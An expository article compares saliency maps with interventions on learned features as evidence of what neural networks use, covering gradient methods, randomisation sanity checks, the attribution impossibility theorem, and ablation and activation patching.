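# Why interventions on learned features give stronger evidence than saliency maps for interpreting neural networks

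## What it means to say that a network uses a feature

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Engineers choose the procedure and the training examples, but not which properties of a photograph or sentence the trained network responds to, and they cannot tell what those properties are by looking at the weights. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to identify them.

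Saliency maps and interventions are two common tools for interpreting neural networks. A saliency map scores each pixel or word of one input by how much it appears to matter to the network's output. For a photograph, the map is usually a coloured overlay, or heatmap. An intervention sets some internal state of the network to a chosen value partway through a run and lets the rest of the computation continue as usual, so that a researcher can see what happens to the output. Researchers have used both to support statements such as "the network uses snow to recognise ski resorts". The evidence needed to support such a statement depends on how networks compute.

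### From input to output

A neural network computes in layers. The input enters as numbers (the brightness of each pixel, or a vector for each word), the first layer computes new numbers from them, and each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and the number or vector that a part of the network computes for a given input is that part's activation. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, describes a forward pass as one repeated step, aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁), where layer l applies its own function fₗ to the activations of the layer before it, and a₀ is the input. A classifier ends by giving a raw score, called a logit, to each class, and a language model gives one to each word that could fill a gap or come next. A fixed formula then turns the logits into probabilities.

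In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A unit in a convolutional layer is one learned filter, which produces a number for every position in the image; the last such layer has 512 units. To find out what each unit responded to, Bau and colleagues compared the places where it was most active (its top 1% of values) with the places where a separate vision model had found heads, trees and some 1,800 other things. Unit 150 matched airplanes, although the network was trained only on scene labels such as "airfield" and "hangar". The match is loose, with an overlap score of 9%, but a threshold on the unit's peak activation told airplane photographs from others in a different image collection with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing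 would give 50%.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) studies BERT, a language model that guesses a hidden word from the words around it. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT should rate "goes" as more likely than "go", which requires keeping track of the singular "boy" despite the plural "keys" next to the gap. At each of its 12 layers, BERT represents every word as a vector of 768 numbers. Whether a noun is singular or plural corresponds to a direction in that space, so a certain weighted sum of the 768 numbers is high for one and low for the other.

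A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of an airplane or grammatical number, that the network represents internally as one unit or as a direction in a layer's activations. Researchers have gradually shifted from studying units to studying directions because single units often respond to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reviews this problem at length. A learned feature is one that the network acquired in training and that a researcher has since located, by inspecting units or with a method such as a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

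Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if it is causally relevant to the network's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as just a subspace of a layer's representations, and showing that it means anything takes further evidence. The second definition is safer for asking whether a network uses its features, because the first already assumes that it does.

### Mattering, encoding and using

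Suppose the scene classifier labels a photograph "ski resort", and someone says it did so because of the snow. This may mean that the snowy part of the picture mattered to the output. It may also mean that the network encodes snow, so that one can tell from its activations whether a picture contains snow. Or it may mean that the network uses snow, in the sense that the output depends on its internal representation of snow. People often confuse these claims, but each can be true while another is false.

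A claim about a region leaves open what the network picked up there, which could have been the whiteness, the slope or the row of pines. According to Bau and colleagues, saliency methods address "where a network looks when it makes a decision", while they themselves ask "what a network is looking for". In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heatmaps for a bird classifier usually point to the head or upper body whatever the species, so the viewer cannot tell whether colour, texture or the shape of a body part decided the classification. Viewers tend to guess anyway and may be wrong, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) treats this risk as a reason to go beyond such maps. In the experiments of *CRAFT* (2022), explanations that gave the concept as well as the location helped people significantly in two of three test scenarios.

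Researchers usually test whether a network encodes a property by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the property from the network's activations. Lasri and colleagues used probes to tell singular from plural nouns almost perfectly from BERT's vectors at every layer. But a probe can also learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang gave words random labels with no linguistic content, and probes reached high accuracy on those too, a result that Joshi and colleagues cite as a warning. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed properties from the activations and measured how much performance fell. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with how important the property is to the task.

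To show that a network uses a feature, one has to change the representation and observe the output. Bau and colleagues forced chosen units in the last convolutional layer to output zero, without changing or retraining the rest of the network. The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy on "ski resort" were ones that matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Silencing those four cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Silencing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept those 20 and silenced the other 492, ski-resort accuracy was still 77.7%. General damage to the network would not produce that pattern. Silencing shows that the output depends on these units, but the evidence that one of them represents snow comes from the earlier matching of units to concepts.

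Lasri and colleagues did the equivalent for a direction. They took a word's vector r and a direction θ found by a probe, and replaced r with r − (θ·r / |θ|²)θ, which removes the component of r along θ. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could recover the word's grammatical number. Doing this to the noun made BERT worse at choosing the verb form. Erasing from the noun the directions that encode number in verbs did not have this effect, so the loss came from the specific directions removed, not from changing the vector in general.

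Their results also include a clear example of a property that the network encodes but does not use. Erasing number from the noun hurt performance only up to the eighth layer. In later layers, a probe can still recover number from the noun almost perfectly, but BERT has apparently already passed the information towards the gap and no longer uses the noun's copy.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same thing in an image model, and also the reverse. Their network counts black squares and rectangles in synthetic pictures. It cuts each picture into patches and keeps a vector for each patch, plus one for an extra summary position that supplies the final answer. They ran it on a picture with two objects and on a copy with one object deleted. They then transplanted single vectors from one run into the other and measured the gap between the logits for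 "two" and "one". In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, yet transplanting that patch's vector changed nothing. In the middle layers the probe did much worse, but moving the vector of an object present in both pictures from the two-object run to the one-object run flipped the answer from one to two.

Lasri and colleagues explain that a property must be extractable for a network to use it, because nothing downstream can depend on absent information, though being extractable is not enough. So the network cannot be using something it does not encode, even though it appears to be. More likely, the probe tested for the wrong property. In pictures with three or four objects, transplants in the middle layers pushed the answer in the right direction but often fell short of the right number, so those vectors probably carry a partial signal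 about quantity rather than the exact count. This is also a toy network, with a perfect score on a dataset of a thousand very plain pictures.

Individual features in language models show a similar split between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an experiment that breaks a model's activations into sparse-autoencoder features and ranks them by how closely they align with a probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the margin between the model's "True" and "False" answers is to them. Perturbing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour, while perturbing features that ranked highly on both lists changed both.

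### Pearl's ladder

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions onto three rungs of a ladder, and Joshi and colleagues apply this ladder to interpretability. The bottom rung is association, which concerns whether two things occur together. Their example is a probe that reads the sentiment of a text from a model's twelfth layer with 92% accuracy. This result supports the claim that sentiment is readable at that layer, but no claim about what the model does with it.

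Intervention, the next rung on Pearl's ladder of causation, tests whether changing A changes B. Suppose a language model reads "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to" and continues with "John". A researcher can replace the activation of one attention head, a component that moves information between words, with the activation it has when the two names are swapped in the prompt. If the answer shifts from "John" towards "Mary", the head contributes to this behaviour on the prompts tested, though other components may too. In Pearl's notation, intervention concerns p(y | do(h = h′)), the probability of output y when the researcher sets the internal state h to h′, rather than p(y | h), its probability when the researcher only observes h.

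Counterfactual questions, at the top of the causal hierarchy, concern a single run that has already happened. For example, if a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", one can ask what it would have written if its fifth layer had held the activations from "The Colosseum is in". Joshi and colleagues argue that swapping in those activations only partly answers this, and that one also needs a model of whatever else determined the original run so that it can be held fixed. This may be less demanding for a network, because the input and the weights fix every activation, and anyone with access can run the same prompt again with the swap in place. Answering the question is still difficult when the claim is about a concept such as location rather than particular activation values, because one has to know that the swap changed only location.

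Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods supported. They concede that some of this mismatch comes from vocabulary. They read "encodes" as a causal claim, but a researcher may use it to mean only that a probe succeeded.

### Two differences at once

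A saliency map describes the input, while an intervention on a learned feature tests the inside of the network. The two also sit on different rungs of the causal ladder. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the field has been slow to notice how often the same techniques are used to study both inputs and network internals. Applying two of those techniques to each gives four combinations.

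| | At the input | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute a score** | Input saliency map: how strongly the output responds to each pixel or word, by calculation | Gradients at internal features: the same calculation for a unit or a direction |
| **Change something and run the network** | Edit to the input, such as occlusion: cover part of the image with a grey square and record the output | Intervention on an internal feature: set its activation to a chosen value and record the output |

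A gradient is the rate at which the output would change if a number changed by a tiny amount. Gradients are attractive because they take little computation. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for every pixel, whereas occlusion needs a new run for each part of the image that one covers. Joshi and colleagues put saliency methods on the rung of association. This slightly understates the evidence from gradients, which come from the network's own equations and are exact for tiny changes. But gradients don't show what happens when the change is big enough to remove the snow from the picture or from the activations.

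Both cells in the bottom row are interventions in Pearl's sense. Occlusion belongs there because its scores measure how the network responds to altered pictures, although people also call the resulting map of scores a saliency map. Occlusion has the advantage of needing no access to the network's internals. Its disadvantage, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, is that the altered inputs are typically unlike the data the network normally handles.

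Saliency maps and interventions on learned features are therefore in opposite corners of the table, top left and bottom right. If interventions give stronger evidence, the reason may be that they change something or that they act inside the network, and the other two corners help to tell which. A gradient at the snow unit concerns a particular property, unlike a score on pixels, but computing it doesn't change the unit. An edit to the input does change something, and a careful edit can even isolate a property. For example, changing "boy" to "boys" should make BERT predict a plural verb. That would show that the noun's number determines the verb's, but not which internal representation is responsible.

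Intervening on a learned feature gives stronger evidence about what a network uses than an input saliency map does, because it changes one internal property and measures the effect on the output. This advantage holds only if the feature's label is accurate and the altered activations stay close to those the network produces on ordinary inputs. For questions about the input alone, a saliency map or an edited input can work as well or better.

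## What saliency maps compute and how they fare in tests

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute a saliency map, and different methods often produce conflicting maps for the same picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of the disagreement arises because the methods compute different quantities, so even an accurate map can mislead a viewer who mistakes the quantity it shows for another.

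### Gradients, averages and covered patches

Let S(x) be the logit that a network gives to one class, say "ski resort", for a picture x, and let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i. The simplest saliency map is the gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ, calculated for every pixel. If the gradient is 2 at some pixel, brightening that pixel alone by a tiny amount t raises the logit by about 2t. A pixel with a gradient of zero can still matter, because of an effect researchers call saturation. Once a picture contains plenty of snow, making the snow slightly whiter may not change the logit, even though removing all the snow would lower it sharply.

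Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value, giving xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. This estimates how much the logit would fall if the pixel went to black, assuming that the slope at the actual picture holds all the way down. Integrated gradients drops that assumption by averaging the slope over a series of pictures. The series starts from a baseline x′, usually a black image, and moves in a straight line to x:

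IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

At α = 0 the network receives the baseline, and at α = 1 it receives the picture. The scores of all the pixels add up to S(x) − S(x′), the difference in logit between the picture and the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it makes a score of 0.3 one pixel's share of that difference. The share depends heavily on the baseline. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero at every black pixel, so a perfectly black dog's coat gets a score of zero however much the network relies on it.

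SHAP also divides up the difference from a baseline, using a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. The score for pixel i is the change in the network's output when that pixel is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one at a time. The inputs still hidden have to be replaced with something, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes two main options. One uses reference values regardless of what is visible, and the other uses values that are plausible given the visible inputs. The two give the same scores only if the inputs are statistically independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

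An occlusion score is simply the drop in the logit when one covers a patch.

Two invented networks show how much these numbers can differ. Each has two inputs, both set to 1, with a baseline of 0. The first network outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the second outputs 1 if either is. Within each network, both inputs get the same scores, which are listed below.

| Method | Both inputs needed: S = x₁x₂ | Either input enough: S = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ |
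|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ |
| SHAP | ½ | ½ |
| Occlusion (set x₁ to 0) | 1 | 0 |

Each of these methods scores the inputs correctly by its own definition. Integrated gradients and SHAP give the same scores for both networks, although removing the first input reduces the first network's output to zero and doesn't change the second's. The gradient and occlusion give different scores for the two networks, but they give zero to both inputs of the second, even though removing both would reduce its output to zero.

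*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) ran a well-known test on three more methods, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. For each unit in the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit with respect to that unit over all positions in the picture and uses the average as the unit's weight. It then adds up the weighted activations at each position and keeps only the positive results, which gives a coarse heatmap of where active units raise the logit. Guided backpropagation modifies the ordinary gradient calculation, which works backwards from the logit through the layers. Most units in these networks are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero at each of these units. Its maps look crisp and convincing, but their values are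 no longer rates of change of the logit. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together.

### Whether a gradient is causal evidence

Like Joshi and colleagues, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* classifies all gradient-based methods as associational and says they become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) more neutrally describes such methods as estimating the local sensitivity of the output to the input.

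"Associational" is a poor description of the plain gradient, which is exact for tiny changes to the input and has no data distribution in its formula. Questions about the scene rather than the pixels do require assumptions about the data, because fresh snow on a real slope would change thousands of pixels together. Methods that average over a distribution, such as SHAP, also require them.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

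Researchers used to choose among saliency methods largely by how plausible the maps looked. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a minimum requirement instead. If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down in 17 stages until no learned weights remained. After each stage, it compared new maps with the originals. It repeated the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random.

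For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the rank correlation between the original and new scores, with their signs kept, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Someone judging the maps by eye would wrongly think the explanation had survived. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, so the input's outline shows through even if the gradients are noise.

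A second test kept the architecture and training procedure but shuffled the labels, so the networks had to memorise them. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit's strokes, and integrated gradients still showed the digit, although many scores had changed sign.

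Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp transitions without using a trained network. To explain how an untrained network can produce such outlines, they analyzed one that applies a single 3×3 filter across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it give a positive result. Within a uniform region, this pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, whether or not the filter has been trained.

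Later writers sometimes overgeneralize these results. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* says that saliency maps remain stable when the parameters are randomized, and lists this as a general failure of feature attribution. Guided backpropagation maps did remain stable, but plain gradient maps changed.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had distorted the comparison between trained and random networks. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network may respond to it, as a trained network should. The two saliency maps would then match even if the method were perfect. Most ImageNet photographs also have a single object in the centre, so the same could happen with them.

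Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of what is visible. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name only the one that belonged to a certain group of five classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. So its maps do depend on the weights when the task requires the network to ignore something visible. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that even a careful randomisation test may be too weak a requirement to rank methods. Their evidence consists of example maps from small custom tasks, and it does not remove the practical problem. On an ordinary photograph, guided backpropagation produces much the same map for a trained network as for a random one, so a user cannot tell from the map whether the network has learned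 anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the way the test is scored. A method scores well when its two maps are dissimilar, so one that outputs fresh random noise for every picture would get a top score. Gradients in ReLU networks are rather noisy, which may account for some of their success on the test.

Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising a network from the top layer down leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should give the lake a low score both before and after the upper layers are randomised. In ResNet-34, which has connections that copy activations past a layer, randomising a single layer left the logits strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed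 similar too. This defence covers partial randomisation, but it doesn't explain why the maps from guided backpropagation stayed similar when every layer was randomised.

Their result that is hardest to reconcile with the test came from a different measure. They blurred regions of a picture in the order a map ranked them and tracked how quickly the network lost confidence in its answer. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the logit backwards through the network and divides it among the contributing units at each layer. A method can do well on this measure while depending little on the weights if it marks places that matter to almost any competent classifier, such as the outlines of the main object. Its maps would help find important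 regions in typical photographs but would not show that a particular network has learned something odd.

Researchers still use the randomisation test, usually alongside others. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes it as a measure of fidelity and describes a later version that averages over noisy copies of the input. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic. The maps from SplitLRP, one of the methods it examines, hardly changed when the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The masks in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) look like the output of an edge detector, yet they pass the test. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the regions chosen for the trained network and for a random one had an overlap score of 0.042 (1 means identical regions).

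Whether a map passes the randomisation test can also depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the versions before and after complete randomisation. That looks like a clear failure, but the overlap between the top tenth of patches in the two versions was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, which looks like a pass. The maps were smooth and had no negative values, and any two maps like that have a high cosine similarity.

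### Planting the cause

A harder test is to train a network to rely on a chosen cue, then check whether saliency maps find it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did this with trojans, faults deliberately trained into a network so that a particular trigger produces a particular wrong answer. They pasted a small picture into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. Afterward, a smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and a green star on a picture of a wallet made it answer "orangutan" 98.0% of the time.

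They then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images containing triggers, for each of two architectures, and computed the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each map and the actual area of the trigger. They scored an edge detector in the same way, as a baseline that any useful method should beat. Only occlusion beat it consistently. The plain gradient and four other methods that, like occlusion, rerun the network on altered inputs beat it on average, by modest margins. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were among those that did not.

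Some of these results reflect how Casper and colleagues scored the maps. A map that highlighted only the smiley's eyes would correlate poorly with the full patch but would still show an engineer where to look. Occlusion also had an advantage, because it covers patches of the image and the triggers were patches. Casper and colleagues note that it struggles with very small features, very large ones and sets of features that act together. The test also favoured all 16 methods by supplying images that contained the trigger, which an engineer looking for an unknown fault would not usually have.

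Casper and colleagues tested whether saliency maps find a real cause. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether the maps also point to causes that don't exist. They trained networks to tell 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs in three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The watermark was a useful clue only in the first condition, and the networks trained in that condition learned to use it. Their area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.92 on pictures with the same pattern of watermarks, and fell to 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on both animals.

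Clark and colleagues then measured how much importance five methods assigned to the watermarked area, relative to the whole picture. The methods were integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation). Whether the test picture carried a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while the network's training condition explained at most 3%. The maps highlighted the watermark whether the network used it as a clue, had learned that it was uninformative, or had been trained without watermarks.

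This undermines a result often cited as proof that saliency maps expose shortcuts. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to show that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings, so while the classifier may well have relied on the watermark, the map would probably have highlighted it even if it hadn't.

Some of the importance given to the watermark in the other two conditions was warranted. Networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse when one appeared (0.87 on the half-watermarked pictures, against 0.90 on clean ones), so the watermark was interfering with their classifications. A network trained in the balanced condition may need to detect the watermark in order to discount it. In both cases the watermarked pixels affect the computation, and a map that marks them is correct in that narrow sense. But the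 map does not show what an engineer wants to know, which is whether the network treats the watermark as evidence for "dog". The signs of the scores might have helped, but Clark and colleagues discarded them. They also did not test the plain gradient, Grad-CAM or occlusion.

A more serious problem appeared when they changed the encoding so that bright pixels had small values instead of large ones. The methods then gave the watermark much less importance. The choice of encoding should not affect what a network relies on, but it does affect any score that is multiplied by the pixel's value.

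### The impossibility theorem

These experiments leave open whether a better-designed method would do better. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for one large family of methods, the problem lies in how the scores are defined. The family consists of all methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone.

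A method with both properties can still mislead readers about how changing an input affects the output, though advocates often present the properties as guarantees. For a function of one input, completeness fixes the score at f(x) minus the output at the baseline. Take x = 1 and a baseline of 0, and compare f(x) = x with f(x) = 3x − 2x². Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives both a score of 1. But at x = 1 the first has slope 1 and the second has slope −1, so someone who took the positive score to mean that increasing the input increases the output would be wrong about the second. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs, because in a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input still gets its one-input score.

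Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. For any behaviour within a small window around the actual value of one input, and for any score, there is a model that behaves that way inside the window and receives that score. The construction keeps the chosen behaviour inside the window and bends the function outside it until the average over the baseline reaches the required value. This works only if part of the baseline lies outside the window, as a black image nearly always does. The model class must also include piecewise linear functions with a few pieces, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent exactly.

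To say what this means for a user, the theorem treats reading a map as a hypothesis test. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications, and an applicant asks whether a higher income would raise her score. The null hypothesis is that the model's output rises with income near her present income, and the alternative is that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and decides, by any rule she likes, whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability that she keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the alternative is true. Both are taken at their worst over all models that fit the hypothesis. For every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

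specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, which already meets this limit. The same limit applies to whether the model responds to an input at all, so one cannot conclude from a score near zero that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that drew this conclusion about criteria for admitting patients.

### How far the theorem reaches

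The theorem concerns what one can infer from attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity, as those of integrated gradients do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises it too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The result also concerns the worst case. It shows that the scores come with no guarantee for a rich class of models, but they could still be informative about most networks that people train. They are informative for a linear model, because its slope is the same everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think that the failure isn't confined to contrived examples. The first is a calculation for a simple family of functions, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. In the setting they analyse, a complete and linear score has a different sign from the slope in more than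 a quarter of cases.

Their other reason comes from experiments with ten networks trained on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They measured each network's true local behaviour by varying one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction, then compared it with the behaviour inferred from the scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. However, the image experiments tested the effects of single pixels, which is a severe test for maps that people read by region. The theorem itself extends to groups of inputs.

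The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. For any network that has a gradient at x, the gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to changes within a small enough window around x, with specificity and sensitivity both equal to 1. The required window size depends on the network and cannot be determined from the gradient. Integrated gradients and SHAP cannot match this accuracy even in arbitrarily small windows, because their scores always depend on the network's behavior far from x, along the path from the baseline or across the other training examples.

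Integrated gradients computes how the difference between a model's output on a picture and its output on a black image divides among the pixels, and none of this counts against using it for that purpose. The theorem bears on using the result to infer how the output would change if the picture were a little different. Most uses of saliency maps depend on that inference.

### Asking the network directly

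The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the network repeatedly to find out. Suppose the question is whether changing an input by up to δ ever moves the output by ε or more, as opposed to leaving it completely unchanged. Pick n values at random within the range, run the network on each, and answer "yes" if the output ever moves. The method never gives a false alarm. It can miss an effect if no random value happens to land near it, but a network whose output changes at a rate of at most L cannot hide an effect of size ε in an arbitrarily narrow gap. The output must differ from its original value over a stretch of about ε/L on either side. The chance of detecting the effect is then

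1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a 5% change in the input and a 1% change in the output, five runs give a 92% chance of detection for a single pixel. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a ten-pixel watermark needs roughly 20,000 runs.

Practical methods reduce the computation by searching instead of sampling blindly. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, start from the premise that gradient-based maps do not directly measure how regions of the input affect the output. They divide a picture into small regions and look for the set of a given size that best supports the network's answer on its own. Their program draws many random sets, runs the network on the picture with everything else masked, keeps the best sets and draws the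 next batch mostly from the regions in them. This can find regions that matter only in combination, which scoring regions one at a time would miss. They also applied the search to two models that answer questions about pictures and sometimes report objects that aren't there. A single mask found by the search corrected 94% of these errors in one model and 96% in the other.

Those figures show that the masks change the model's answer, which is more direct evidence than a heatmap's resemblance to an object. They are less informative about ordinary pictures, because a search for the mask with the largest effect may find one that works by producing an image unlike those the model normally receives.

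## What an intervention on an internal state measures

Running a network on masked or altered pictures shows how its output depends on the input. A researcher who wants to learn how the output depends on an intermediate computation has to change that computation.

### Overwriting one activation

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe a neural network as a structural causal model, a set of variables in which a fixed function computes each one from those before it. The variables are the network's activations, and the input supplies the starting conditions. The intervention do(H = h′) replaces the function for one activation H with the constant h′. H then no longer depends on the input or on earlier layers, while every later function stays as it was. If y(x) is the output for input x, the effect of the intervention is

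y(x | do(H = h′)) − y(x).

The measurement takes two forward passes on the same input x. The first runs normally. In the second, the researcher overwrites the activation H when the computation reaches it, and the later layers compute from the new value. Nothing else differs between the runs, so any change in the output comes from overwriting H.

This difference is the total effect, which includes every route from H to the output. A language model has many such routes because each layer adds its result to a running sum that all later layers read. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a refinement called path patching, which lets the change reach only one chosen later component. Path patching can show whether component A affects the output only through component B, or affects it directly while B amplifies the signal.

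The result also depends on h′. Suppose a unit that responds to snow has an activation of 5 on a photograph of a ski resort, and each point of activation adds 2 to the "ski resort" logit. The common kinds of intervention would then give these results:

| Intervention | Value written in | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −10 |
| Mean ablation | 1, the unit's average over many photographs | −8 |
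| Resample ablation | 0.5, its value on a randomly drawn photograph of a beach | −9 |
| Activation patching | 2, its value on a photograph of the same resort in summer | −6 |
| Steering | 8, the original value plus 3 | +6 |

All five numbers are correct. They differ because each intervention compares the unit's actual value with a different alternative, much as integrated gradients gives different scores for different baselines.

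### Ablation

Ablation removes a feature by replacing its value with one that carries no information about the current input, most simply zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that Michel and colleagues used zero ablation in 2019 to test BERT's 144 attention heads and found that most contributed very little to performance.

For many activations, though, zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect a component to rest there, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. If a component's output always lies between 39 and 41, setting it to zero removes the small variation that carries information, but also a constant of about 40 that later layers may depend on. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which removes only the variation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computed this average from 20,000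 samples, separately for each position in the text.

Fixing units at their mean activation can do more damage than fixing them at zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that it did significantly more damage in image classifiers. A likely reason is that these units were ReLUs, which output zero when their pattern is absent. Zero is therefore an ordinary value for them, while fixing them at the mean acts as if every image contained a faint version of the pattern.

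Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value on another input, drawn at random. The network really produces these values, but the result depends on which input is drawn. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts and found that the effect varied substantially among them, although on average the ablated layer's own contribution to the answer fell to about zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* instead proposes searching for the constant replacement value that harms the model's performance least.

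Ablating a component removes all the information its activation carries. When a language model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry the information that the text is English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. If ablating a component stops the model from answering "Rome", the loss of any of these could be the reason.

### Patching and steering

Activation patching narrows this down by taking the new value from a second input that differs from the first in a chosen way. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several second inputs for the Colosseum prompt. One is "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark and keeps the language. If replacing a component's activation with its value on this input moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. Another is the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", which changes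 the language and keeps the landmark.

Patching therefore detects only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. If the inputs are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching will find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden but miss those that establish that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. So a component may be essential to the behaviour even if patching it has no effect.

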